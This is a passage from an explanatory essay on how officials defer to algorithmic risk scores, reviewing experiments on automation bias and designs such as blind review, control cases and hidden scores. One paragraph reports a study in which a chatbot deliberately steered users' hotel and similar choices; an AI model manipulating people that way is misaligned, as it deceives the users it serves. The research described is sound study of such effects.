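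Most judges already knew the ratings, so the recommendation gave them little new information about the defendant. The results fit Albright's explanation that following the recommendation protected judges from blame if the defendant was later rearrested. A benefits official might also fear blame for approving a flagged claim, and might refuse a claimant she believes. The definition of independence covers her too, because it concerns what she decides, not what she thinks.

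*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that threshold comparisons measure effects only for people right at the cutoff. Officials who disregard a red label on a score of 0.81 might still defer to one on a score of 0.99.

### Accidental scoring errors

Software faults sometimes show officials a wrong score for a real person, which researchers aren't allowed to do deliberately. If the agency later works out the correct scores, it can compare cases that were displayed with the same score but should have had different ones. Officials who followed the score blindly would treat these cases alike. De-Arteaga and colleagues used this method after a fault at Allegheny County's child protection hotline.

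Suppose that a benefits agency finds the following after a fault:

| Displayed score | Correct score | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 45% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 60% |

The reviewers refused more of the claims whose displayed score was too low than of those whose low score was correct, so they weren't following the score blindly and must have noticed something in the files. But they refused 60 percent of similar claims when the screen showed the correct 0.8, so the wrong score seems to have lowered their refusal rate by 15 percentage points. An agency that compared only the top two rows would miss this effect.

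Even the full comparison assumes that the fault affected cases more or less at random. If it mostly affected people who had recently moved, the reviewers might have been responding to the move. They may also have known things that the agency's data didn't record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* raises this difficulty for any study of past decisions. The correct score is only what the model should have displayed, and it may still be wrong about the claimant. The comparison also requires both scores, so it can't be done at an agency that overwrites its records, as Denmark's benefits agency told Amnesty it did.

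A fault can also hide scores altogether. In a county in the western United States, child protection teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used this difference to study the tool's effect in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child protection experiment that randomly varied access to a score. Such comparisons test the effect of having a score available, but they are less useful for measuring the effect of one score rather than another. If high scores led to more investigations and low scores to fewer, the total number might hardly change even though staff followed every score.

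### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another official decides the same file without seeing the score or her colleague's decision. Guo and colleagues' definition requires a judgement made before anyone consulted the machine, and this review comes close to supplying one. The method is also practical because the agency can use real claims without altering any scores.

Officials disagree even when no model is involved, so the agency needs two blind reviews of some files to learn how much disagreement is normal. It should also assign reviewers at random, or it may mistake a strict official for a deferential one. Suppose the reviewers who saw scores refuse 190 of the 500 claims and the blind reviewers refuse 110. If nearly all the extra refusals are of claims with high scores, the scores are the likely cause. To learn whether those refusals were mistakes, the agency must find out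 the truth about at least a sample of them.

Asking one official to decide the same case twice, first without the score and then with it, keeps differences between officials from affecting the comparison. But she may stick to her first answer out of pride, and deciding before she sees the score may make her more careful than usual.

The second reviewer also needs the file as it stood before the score affected it. If a high score led a colleague to request six months of bank statements, and he wrote "unexplained deposits" on the front page, hiding the score won't make her review blind.

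As with DWP's reviewers, hiding the score also does not remove the suspicion that comes with any referral. If that suspicion leads both officials to read an innocent gap in the paperwork as evidence of fraud, they will agree, and the agency will wrongly conclude that the model had no influence.

### Control cases

Control cases can reduce this suspicion and help measure it. If the agency in the example adds 500 claims drawn at random from the 9,500 that the model did not refer, it can expect about 5 of them to be false. The mixed queue of 1,000 would contain about 105 false claims, or 10.5 percent, compared with 20 percent among the referrals alone. A reviewer who knew this would have reason to start about half as suspicious of each claim.

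If A and B each refused legitimate controls as often as legitimate referrals, A would refuse about 30 of the 500 controls and B about 130. Unless the agency believed that a quarter of ordinary claims were false, it could see that something was wrong with B's decisions without knowing the truth about any one claim. If B refused far fewer controls when she couldn't see any scores, deference would be a good explanation for her refusals. If hiding the scores made no difference, she might be too strict, or she might still be suspicious of everything in the queue.

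The agency could separate these two explanations by randomly assigning control claims to two queues, one mostly referrals and the other mostly controls, and telling staff truthfully which was which. If the same reviewers refused more of the controls in the queue of referrals, the likely reason would be that most of the other claims there were referrals.

Controls are a poor measure of how much fraud reviewers miss, because 5 false claims are too few to calculate a reliable rate. They would also subject about 495 honest people to a check they would otherwise have avoided, and even A, the better reviewer, would wrongly refuse about 25 of them. An agency could avoid most of this harm by paying the controls on time and treating the reviewer's decision as a test, as long as she didn't know which claims were controls.

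## Experiments with invented cases

Researchers have run several experiments with invented or closed cases, where a misleading score can't hurt anybody. The experiments concern teachers, defendants, borrowers, school pupils and job applicants, so they apply to tax and benefit offices only by analogy.

### The Dutch school board studies

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a high school. The school had taken on three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so participants had to choose one to let go. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The instructions described the score as 95 percent accurate.

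The table always showed one teacher with a score of 4 and two others with 6 and 8, but the teacher with the 4 never had the worst written evaluation and sometimes had the best. Anyone who let her go was therefore following the score over the written evidence. The researchers had in mind Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record and reputation.

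About half of the participants were told that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the rest that consultants had. The earlier experiments reviewed in the study had compared people who saw a score with people who saw none. That comparison couldn't show whether people were deferring to a machine in particular or would have given any expert's score the same weight.

Ordinary citizens took part in the first two studies, in early 2020. They were plausible participants because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. The third study, in February 2021, used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. The table shows how many people in each group let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

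| Participants | Told that an algorithm produced the score | Told that consultants produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2: 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3: 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

At least 88 percent of every group overrode the score. Citizens did not defer noticeably more to the algorithm than to the consultants. In the first two studies combined, 11.1 percent deferred to the algorithm and 10.5 percent to the consultants. Given the margin of error, the algorithm could have increased deference by about four percentage points, but not by a large amount. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

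Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, meaning that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm against other evidence than to follow a human expert. Scores may still influence officials, because everyone in the studies saw a score and nobody knows what the same people would have decided without one.

Automation bias in the simpler sense of following a machine against better evidence also seems to have been rare, and the table above may overstate it. Between 6 and 11 percent of each group let go the third teacher, whom neither the score nor the written evaluation ranked last. Some of these participants were presumably careless or had reasons of their own, and the same may be true of some who appeared to follow the score. Among civil servants who thought an algorithm had produced the score, more chose the third teacher (6.0 percent) than the teacher with the 4.

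### A Moroccan name

In the second study, about half of the participants saw the lowest-scoring teacher with the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, instead of a typical Dutch surname. If people adhere to scores selectively, more of them should accept a low score for a teacher from a group they stereotype. The third study repeated the test with the civil servants. The figures below, which cover only participants of Dutch descent, again show how many let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

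| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

With both sources combined, 12.3 percent of citizens let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go and 8.6 percent let the Dutch teacher go. This gap, about 14 people out of 383, is the study's evidence for selective adherence, and it is fairly weak. It is statistically significant on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

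The algorithm did not widen the gap. Nearly all of the gap came from citizens who thought consultants had produced the score. Among those who thought an algorithm had, the name made a difference of one percentage point. The difference between the two groups could easily be chance, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the results as a single effect that applies to both kinds of advice. Still, these figures give little support to worries specifically about algorithms.

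The design also makes it hard to distinguish selective adherence from plain prejudice. Only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan name, so some participants may have been readier to dismiss El Amrani whatever her score. A version in which she scored 8 would have helped to settle this. The difference matters to an agency because hiding scores from its staff would prevent selective adherence but not prejudice.

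The civil servants showed the opposite effect. They let the Moroccan-Dutch teacher go in 5.0 percent of cases and the Dutch teacher in 8.3 percent, a statistically significant difference.

The timing of the survey probably explains much of this. It went out a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which officials and an algorithm both singled out families of foreign descent. A third of the civil servants brought up the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants more alert to discrimination and warier of algorithms. They are less convinced that professional training protected the civil servants, since other research has found plenty of discrimination by officials.

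One piece of evidence supports them on the second point. Among the 498 civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the consultants. The difference is not significant, though a real one could go undetected in a group that small. This doesn't explain the result for the Moroccan name. The civil servants were invited through a panel linked to the government, and they had just seen a government fall over discrimination. They could have guessed why the survey included a teacher called El Amrani, and may have answered as they thought they should.

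The two studies also differed in both who took part and when. If the researchers had surveyed civil servants before the scandal, or more citizens after it, they could have separated the effect of the job from the effect of the news. Without that comparison, the studies do not establish that officials are less prone to selective adherence than the public.

### Green and Chen's defendants and borrowers

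People rely on a score much more when they see nothing that contradicts it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) paid 554 Americans to predict online whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if a court released them. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants whom courts had released, so the researchers knew what had happened. About half of the participants also saw a risk score with each profile.

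Green and Chen measured the score's influence as

*I* = (*t* − *c*) ÷ (*r* − *c*)

where *c* is the average prediction by people who didn't see the score, *t* is the average by people who did, and *r* is the score itself. If people would have said 40 percent unaided, the score is 60 percent, and people who see it say 52 percent, the influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. The actual average was 0.61. Participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

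Seeing the score improved participants' predictions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people without the score averaged 0.756 and people with it averaged 0.786. But the score alone would have reached 0.807, so most participants would have done better by copying it. The few who said they had copied it got the best results. Participants who felt more confident tended to predict worse.

The score also affected predictions differently by race. When it was higher than people's unaided guess, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When it was lower, there was no real difference. This is better evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch result, because it compares how far the score moved people from their unaided guess. The difference by race was small in absolute terms. Scores that were higher than people's guesses raised the predicted risk by 7.5 percentage points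 for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones, a gap that could be due to chance.

Part of the reason seems to have been that participants counted past convictions twice. They were more willing to follow a high score if the defendant had many convictions, although the score already took these into account. Black defendants had more convictions on average. A benefits reviewer who also counted a factor twice could treat groups differently without any feelings about their background.

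In a second paper, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested whether people rely on a score more when it is right. They recruited 1,156 people to judge defendants and 732 to judge loan applicants, and presented the score in five ways, such as on its own, with an explanation, or after participants had made their own prediction. Reliance rose with the quality of the prediction in only one of the ten combinations of subject and presentation, which was loans with an explanation. It fell as quality rose in three combinations, and there was no clear relationship in the other six.

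Participants did poorly partly because the test was hard. Green and Chen judged each prediction by what the person later did. Even if a score of 20 percent is perfectly calibrated, one in five of the people who receive it will miss court or default, and the score will look poor in each of those cases. Their profiles may have contained no hint of this, and nobody could have reliably picked out these cases from seven facts about a stranger. A reviewer with a bank statement that contradicts the score has a much better chance of recognizing when the score is wrong.

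The third experiment comes closest to a benefits decision. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 1,100 people consider applications for government home-improvement loans. Such loans exist partly to help people on low incomes whom banks turn away, so an official has to weigh the risk of default against the programme's purpose. Another 1,040 people considered defendants whom a court could jail before trial.

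Green and Chen wanted to know whether a score changes only how risky an applicant seems, or also how much risk people will accept. They had one group estimate each applicant's risk and a different group make the decisions, because asking the decision-makers to estimate risk would have made them think about it. Within each group, some people saw a score and others didn't.

Seeing the scores lowered people's average estimate of an applicant's risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent and made the estimates more accurate. But the rejection rate barely changed, going from 22.1 to 23.1 percent, because people who saw a score also became more cautious. An applicant whom people thought 30 percent likely to default had an 8.7 percent chance of being rejected without a score and an 18.8 percent chance with one. In Green and Chen's simulations, rejections would have fallen to about 15 percent if the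 scores had changed only the estimates of risk.

The participants didn't notice how the scores affected their decisions. Those who had seen scores expressed less support than the others for basing decisions on risk. In the jail experiment, the scores slightly reduced detention overall but widened the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points.

An agency could easily miss an effect like this. If it introduced a fraud score and its refusal rate stayed the same, it would probably conclude that the score had made no difference. Randomly varying the score wouldn't reveal the extra caution either, because people in the loan experiment became more cautious at every level of risk. The agency would have to compare reviewers who see scores with reviewers who don't. However, the experiment used one group's risk estimates to infer what another group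 thought, and lay people may care less than a loan officer about what the programme is for.

### Leaving the worst errors alone

Agencies often defend human review as a way to limit the model's worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested this in *Putting a human in the loop* with 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students. The participants predicted how well American high school pupils had done in a maths test, using nine facts about each pupil. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers had selected the two sets of advice to be almost identical. One group had to submit the advice unchanged, while the other group, of 184 people, could change it first.

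The second group did little rubber-stamping and changed 63 percent of the estimates, even though accepting the pre-filled advice took no effort. But the changes made the predictions slightly worse on average. The typical error was 17.4 percentiles when people had to accept the advice and 18.0 when they could alter it.

Participants were also less likely to adjust large errors, which Sele and Chugunova defined as the worst quarter of the recommendations, those at least 26 percentiles from the truth. Participants adjusted 60 percent of these and 64 percent of the rest, and they made smaller changes when they adjusted large errors. They were equally likely to change the model's advice and the other person's, but changed the model's by a little less. This is a small sign that participants deferred more to a machine, which the Dutch studies had not found among citizens.

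The four-point gap is modest, and participants had little information to help them catch the model's errors, since they saw only the same nine facts it used. If a pupil from a poor family with modest ambitions did brilliantly in the test, the model would be badly wrong, but nothing in the profile would give a person reason to suspect it. Such a pupil is an exception to the patterns behind both human and model predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence against asking staff to second-guess a model using only the model's inputs. It is much weaker evidence about caseworkers who can gather more information, for example by telephoning a landlord.

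Participants do not seem to have drawn this lesson. Asked how often a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), they gave an average answer of 75.

### Professionals and biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. The Commission described one AI as a generic system that discriminated and the other as programmed to be fair.

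The professionals followed the AI's advice in 55 percent of cases, and Gaudeul and colleagues found that they were just as likely to follow it when it was biased. Human oversight therefore did not filter out the AI's discrimination. According to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it.

The 55 percent figure is hard to interpret by itself, because the professionals would have made some of the same choices unaided. The lack of a difference between the two AIs is more informative, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was careless, because discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions. A loan officer who sees the AI turn down one woman can't know that it would have approved a man with the same finances. Similarly, Amsterdam's screeners could hardly have noticed Smart Check's bias from their own queue.

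A University of Washington experiment on hiring showed this problem especially clearly. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants chose three of five job applicants to interview. Four of the five had equal qualifications, and names or memberships such as "Asian Student Union Treasurer" signalled their race. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The 90% in the headline of Norton (2026), *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, is far higher than the rate in the Dutch studies, where about one in ten people followed a low score.

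The two results are compatible. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that gave them a reason to reject the score, whereas people choosing between equally qualified applicants had no reason to reject the recommendation. Many of their choices to follow it were individually defensible. A benefits agency should therefore expect a biased model to do the most harm in unclear cases, where even a conscientious reviewer is likely to let the score decide.

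### From the experiment to the office

None of these experiments tested benefits officers on benefit claims or auditors on tax returns. Green and Chen argue that lay people are still a useful guide, because judges and financial professionals have shown many of the same biases, and because lay people in earlier experiments used risk scores much as judges do in practice.

Some officials give scores far less weight than Green and Chen's participants did. In the college admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective American university decided 19,545 real applications with a score on the screen. Two models placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but showing officers the more favourable of the two scores didn't meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays and letters of recommendation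 to judge by.

Other officials seem to almost always follow scores. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend, and they confirm or change its assessment by clicking one of two buttons. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the tool 96.8 percent of the time, although its precision is only 18 percent. Some of that agreement may be justified if most inmates are plainly low-risk. The experiments don't provide a single rate of deference that an agency could apply to its own staff.

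Workload is probably the most important thing missing from these experiments. The Dutch participants saw the conflicting evidence beside the score, in a table they could read in a minute. Half of the people in Green and Chen's first experiment finished all 25 predictions within 12 minutes, because each profile was only a few lines long. These experiments measure how people weigh evidence they have already seen. A reviewer with a forty-page file has to decide whether to look for that evidence, and she might decide not to if the score is high. Reviewers in a busy office may therefore defer to the score more often than the Dutch participants did.

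Officials also have different incentives from people in experiments. Green and Chen paid people for accurate predictions and penalised errors equally in both directions. An official has a reason to refuse claims if her manager counts the fraud she finds, and a reason to approve them if she dreads appeals. Neither pressure has much to do with accuracy, and it is hard to guess which would be stronger in a given office.

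Each Dutch participant made a single decision, but repeated use of a system could also change how much officials defer to it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials might defer more once they are used to a system that performs well, as people in aviation seem to have done. But a reviewer who finds that most of the cases her model refers are legitimate may grow sceptical instead.

Some of Green and Chen's participants found out after each prediction what the person had actually done. Their predictions got worse, and in the defendant task were little or no better than those of people who had never seen a score. The feedback could only be yes or no, so many participants who received it began to predict 0 or 100 percent.

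### Position in the list

Agencies often give reviewers a ranked queue, but participants in the experiments by Green and Chen and by Sele and Chugunova saw one case at a time. Sele and Chugunova also showed every participant the cases in the same order, so their results can't separate the effect of a profile from the effect of its position in that order.

In their first study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc shuffled the order of the three teachers in the table, which made no significant difference to how often people followed the score. But the order of that table had no meaning, whereas a return is at the top of an IRS classifier's pile because a model gave it a high score. Its position can therefore influence her even if nobody shows her the score.

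A file's position in the list might matter for other reasons too. An official who starts at the top may see a run of bad returns and expect the next one to be bad, or may be tired by the two-hundredth. With invented cases, researchers could show two groups of officials the same files in the same order and tell only one group that a model had ranked them. Both groups would be equally tired and would have seen the same run of bad returns, so if the group told about the model refused more of the files near the top, the likely cause would be its belief in the ranking.

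## Experiments that change what the reviewer sees or must do

An agency worried that reviewers defer to its model can keep the model and change what reviewers see or must do. It might delay or hide the score, add reasons or a warning, or require reviewers to explain their decisions. Among benefit agencies, DWP hides the score and mixes in control cases, and Amsterdam's Smart Check showed the reasons for its label. But neither DWP nor Amsterdam has published a comparison of staff working with and without the measure, so the experimental evidence comes from other settings, such as university admissions and online studies with volunteers.

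### Deciding before the score appears

People who see a number before judging something tend to start from that number and adjust, which psychologists call anchoring. If a reviewer records her judgment before seeing the risk score, the score can't anchor that judgment.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed the same way. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the witnesses. Half of the participants judged each case, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed their judgement. The other half saw the rating first, as officials usually do, and then judged the case. The table shows how many people agreed with the witnesses when the AI was wrong.

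| | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no rating on screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Decision to confirm or change the rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

Judging the case before seeing the rating made people's initial judgements much more accurate, but most of the benefit disappeared once they saw the incorrect rating. At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the case correctly then gave up the right answer. The remaining difference between the groups, 43 percent versus 34 percent, could easily be due to chance.

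Few people adopted the AI's rating outright. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 did so and 32 chose "medium", halfway between the AI and the witnesses. A benefits reviewer might compromise similarly by asking for more documents, which would leave an honest claimant waiting.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer evidence. Again, judging first made little difference to the final decisions. Among those who judged first, about 31 percent decided correctly in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30 percent of the others.

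They suggest letting the person decide first, using the AI as a second opinion, and having a third party settle disagreements. This could create a lot of extra work. In the earlier example of 500 referred claims, the careful Reviewer A disagreed with the model about 390, so somebody else would have to read those files.

Asking for a first judgement is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing only an explanation, but people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

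These designs also made people rely less on correct advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). A reviewer who resents repeating an extra step 30 times a day may start typing anything to get past it.

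### Hiding the score

If people abandon correct judgements when they see a wrong score, the obvious remedy is never to show the score. In the top row of the table, participants who hadn't yet seen the wrong rating did far better than those who had, which supports this remedy.

Hiding the score reduces reviewers' accuracy most when the score is right and the file is hard to interpret. In the first Spanish experiment, the AI rated the other two cases correctly. Among people who had seen those ratings before judging, 63 percent judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 percent of those who hadn't. The second experiment found no such difference, perhaps because the researchers had removed the more ambiguous witness statements.

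An agency could also hide scores only when the model's prediction is uncertain. This assumes that reviewers do better alone on those cases. Sargeant and colleagues think that assumption is often unwarranted, because a prediction can be uncertain when there is little evidence, and the reviewer may have no better evidence than the model used. They also cite research in which withholding uncertain predictions widened the gap in accuracy between groups.

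### Showing uncertainty

Sargeant and colleagues prefer to keep the prediction on screen and add a yellow flag when it is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If *p* is the model's probability that a claim is false, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This equals 1 when *p* is 50 percent and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 100 percent. If an agency set the limit at 0.9, claims with a probability between about 32 and 68 percent would get a flag.

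Such a flag could mislead a benefits reviewer. In the example of 10,000 claims, one referred claim in five was false. A claim with a 20 percent probability of being false has an entropy of 0.72, so it would get no flag, and a reviewer might take the missing flag to mean that the model rated fraud as nearly certain. She would learn more from a plain statement that about one in five claims like this is false. The flag also depends only on the data the model has. If that data left out a letter explaining a large bank deposit, the model could assign a high probability of fraud to an honest claim, and no flag would appear.

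There is some evidence that showing a model's confidence helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw how confident the AI was relied on its advice more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking people to reflect on their own confidence made no significant difference, and people who answered reflective questions about the AI's advice still tended to follow wrong advice.

### The college admissions experiment

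The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues examined a different kind of uncertainty. Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about the same person, so a person's score depends partly on which model the institution chose. Lee and colleagues tested whether that choice affected who got in, but they never told the officers how uncertain a score was.

The university had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic, while applications had risen. It introduced a score from 1 to 10 to help officers decide where to focus. The score showed which tenth of the pool an applicant fell into when ranked by likelihood of admission, as estimated from past decisions. Officers treated it as a rough guide, and no score automatically admitted, rejected or rerouted anyone.

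Lee and colleagues trained two models, one on applicants from 2020–21 and the other on applicants from both 2019–20 and 2020–21. They randomly chose which model's score officers saw for each of 19,545 applicants in the next cycle. The models gave different scores to 14,305 of these applicants, and the average difference across all 19,545 was about 1.5 steps.

"Algorithmic sensitivity" here is the average of

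*Y*(higher score shown) − *Y*(lower score shown)

over the applicants whose scores differed, where *Y* is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Nobody can observe both values for one person, but the random choice makes the two groups comparable.

Officers admitted about 4.4 percent of applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could well be due to chance (p = 0.21). In the office's ordinary records, admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which would have suggested that the score strongly affected decisions. But the officers and the models mostly favoured the same applicants, whichever score was displayed.

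The result rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. Only 4 percent of applicants get in, so one point is a quarter of an applicant's chance. The experiment is therefore good evidence against wholesale deference but weaker evidence against a modest influence.

The results for larger disagreements are also somewhat uncertain. Among the 2,213 applicants whose scores differed by three steps, officers admitted about 4.0 percent when they saw the higher score and 1.6 percent when they saw the lower one. Lee and colleagues report inconsistent effects at different gaps, but their table gives some of them the wrong sign. Where the first model's score was three steps higher, for example, the table shows a fall in admissions, although the rates beside it are 5.3 percent with the higher score and 1.6 percent with the lower. The corrected effects are still erratic. When the scores differed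 by five steps, officers admitted more of the people whose lower score they saw, though this group had only 462 applicants. If officers had been deferring to the score, the effect should have grown with the gap.

Several features of the process may have protected applicants. The officers were experienced, they had recommendation letters that were not in the models' data, and the score came without a recommended decision. Lee and colleagues didn't vary any of these, so they can't tell which mattered. A benefits agency that copied the 1-to-10 score but opened a fraud investigation for every 9 or 10 would have a very different system.

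### Giving reasons for the score

Explaining a risk score gives a reviewer something to check, but it can also make a wrong score more persuasive. Buçinca and colleagues noted in 2021 that explanations didn't seem to reduce over-reliance on AI, and that some studies suggested they increased it.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared written reasoning with text highlighting as ways to explain AI suggestions in decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, written reasoning significantly increased people's reliance on it, while highlighting had no noticeable effect. People who saw no AI suggestions made the fewest errors of this kind, so neither explanation removed the harm of a wrong suggestion.

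Highlighting may do less damage than a written explanation because it directs reviewers to the evidence without presenting an argument for a conclusion. In a benefits office, a reviewer could probably check three unexplained deposits highlighted on a bank statement faster than a fluent paragraph on why they suggest undeclared work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues' framework helps explain why the findings conflict. In it, people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefits, so a reason is useful if it makes a wrong score easier to catch. A reviewer with 30 files to finish might check how many addresses a claimant has, but accept a score such as Denmark's "atypical resident" without checking it.

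### When agreeing is easier than disagreeing

Suppose a reviewer can accept a high-risk label with one click but must write a justification to clear the claimant. If each justification takes five minutes, Reviewer A, who rightly approved most of her 500 referred claims, would spend about 32 hours explaining her 390 overrides, while a colleague who refused everyone would spend none. The interface would make it easier to accept the score than to reject it, even if both reviewers had the same legal authority to reject it.

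Some government tools also make it harder to disagree with an assessment than to accept it. Agudo and colleagues report that prison staff in Catalonia can confirm RisCanvi's assessment of an inmate by themselves, but a different person has to validate any change. This may be one reason staff agree with the tool almost 97 percent of the time. The second check can also be a sensible precaution where a mistake might lead to a violent crime.

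Requiring an extra step to override a score doesn't always make reviewers defer to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners at Allegheny County's child protection hotline were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. But nobody knows how many more mistakes they would have corrected without that requirement. *SimClinician* (2025) tried to estimate the effect of a similar step by simulating clinicians. Under some policies, adding a confirmation step made them two or three percentage points less likely to raise the AI's rating, though this figure partly reflects the assumptions behind the simulation.

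In Britain, the Home Office's immigration enforcement staff use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). According to a 2024 decision by the ICO, the data protection regulator, the department told it that IPIC applies "business rules" to recommend the next action to consider, so that staff spend less time searching for cases. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained from the department, argues that the design encourages rubber-stamping. One of its complaints is that officials have longer to reverse a decision to reject a recommendation than a decision to accept one.

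In August 2025, the group complained to the regulator that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*. The Home Office's description explains the tool's purpose but doesn't show how much harder it is to reject a recommendation than to accept one. The Catalan rule is a clearer example.

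An agency could also require written reasons for agreement, so that agreeing no longer saves time. In the example, Reviewer A's paperwork would rise from about 32 hours to 42, and the colleague who refused everyone would also spend 42 hours on it.

It is less clear that writing makes people judge better. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people made choices such as booking a hotel with help from a chatbot that tried to manipulate them. Without a warning, they followed its steering 72 percent of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 54 percent. When people had to write a response to the warning, the rate was 63 percent, not significantly different from either of the other two.

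Each group had only about 30 people, so writing may have helped a little or weakened the warning. The study also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. A person who has to defend a choice may look only for arguments in its favour. Neither study tested officials deciding claims, but the results give an agency little reason to expect a mandatory text box to produce independent judgement.

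*AI Watchdog* also tested briefing people in advance, which resembles the training many agencies rely on. Briefed participants followed the chatbot about 60 percent of the time, a reduction too small to be statistically significant in a study of this size.

### Making reviewers answerable for accuracy

Reviewers sometimes defer for reasons that have little to do with attention or understanding. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses an official who suffers an extra loss if she goes against a cautious recommendation and the outcome is bad. In a benefits office, that loss could be the blame for paying a false claim that the model had flagged.

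Suppose a reviewer considers paying a false claim and refusing an honest one equally bad. She will refuse a claim if she thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to be false. If paying a *flagged* false claim is twice as bad for her, because an auditor will ask why she ignored the warning, she will refuse a flagged claim if she thinks it is more than 33 percent likely to be false. She might then read the whole file carefully, conclude that the claimant is probably honest, and still refuse the claim. Better explanations wouldn't help, because she hasn't misunderstood anything.

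The paper proposes changing the algorithm to recommend the cautious option less often and to withhold information when it is least certain of the right decision. An agency could instead change the incentives by holding the reviewer equally responsible for both kinds of mistake. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students doing a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

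Benefit agencies are more likely to discover wrongful payments than wrongful refusals. A later check may reveal that a paid claim was false, but an honest claimant who was refused may give up and never appear in the statistics. If managers count only the mistakes they discover, "accountability for accuracy" will mostly punish reviewers for approving claims. A fair version would require the agency to investigate a random sample of refusals as thoroughly as it investigates payments.

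### Planted cases and smaller caseloads

An agency could also plant files with known answers and deliberately wrong scores in the queue. If reviewers know that some scores are wrong on purpose, they have a reason to check all of them. Some airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. DWP's control cases differ because they are real requests, and the department doesn't know in advance which are honest.

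Agudo and colleagues planted wrong ratings in a third of their cases to measure deference, and they didn't warn anyone, so their experiments can't show whether planted errors make people more careful. It takes many planted files to estimate how often an individual reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. Staff who expect planted errors may also start to distrust correct scores.

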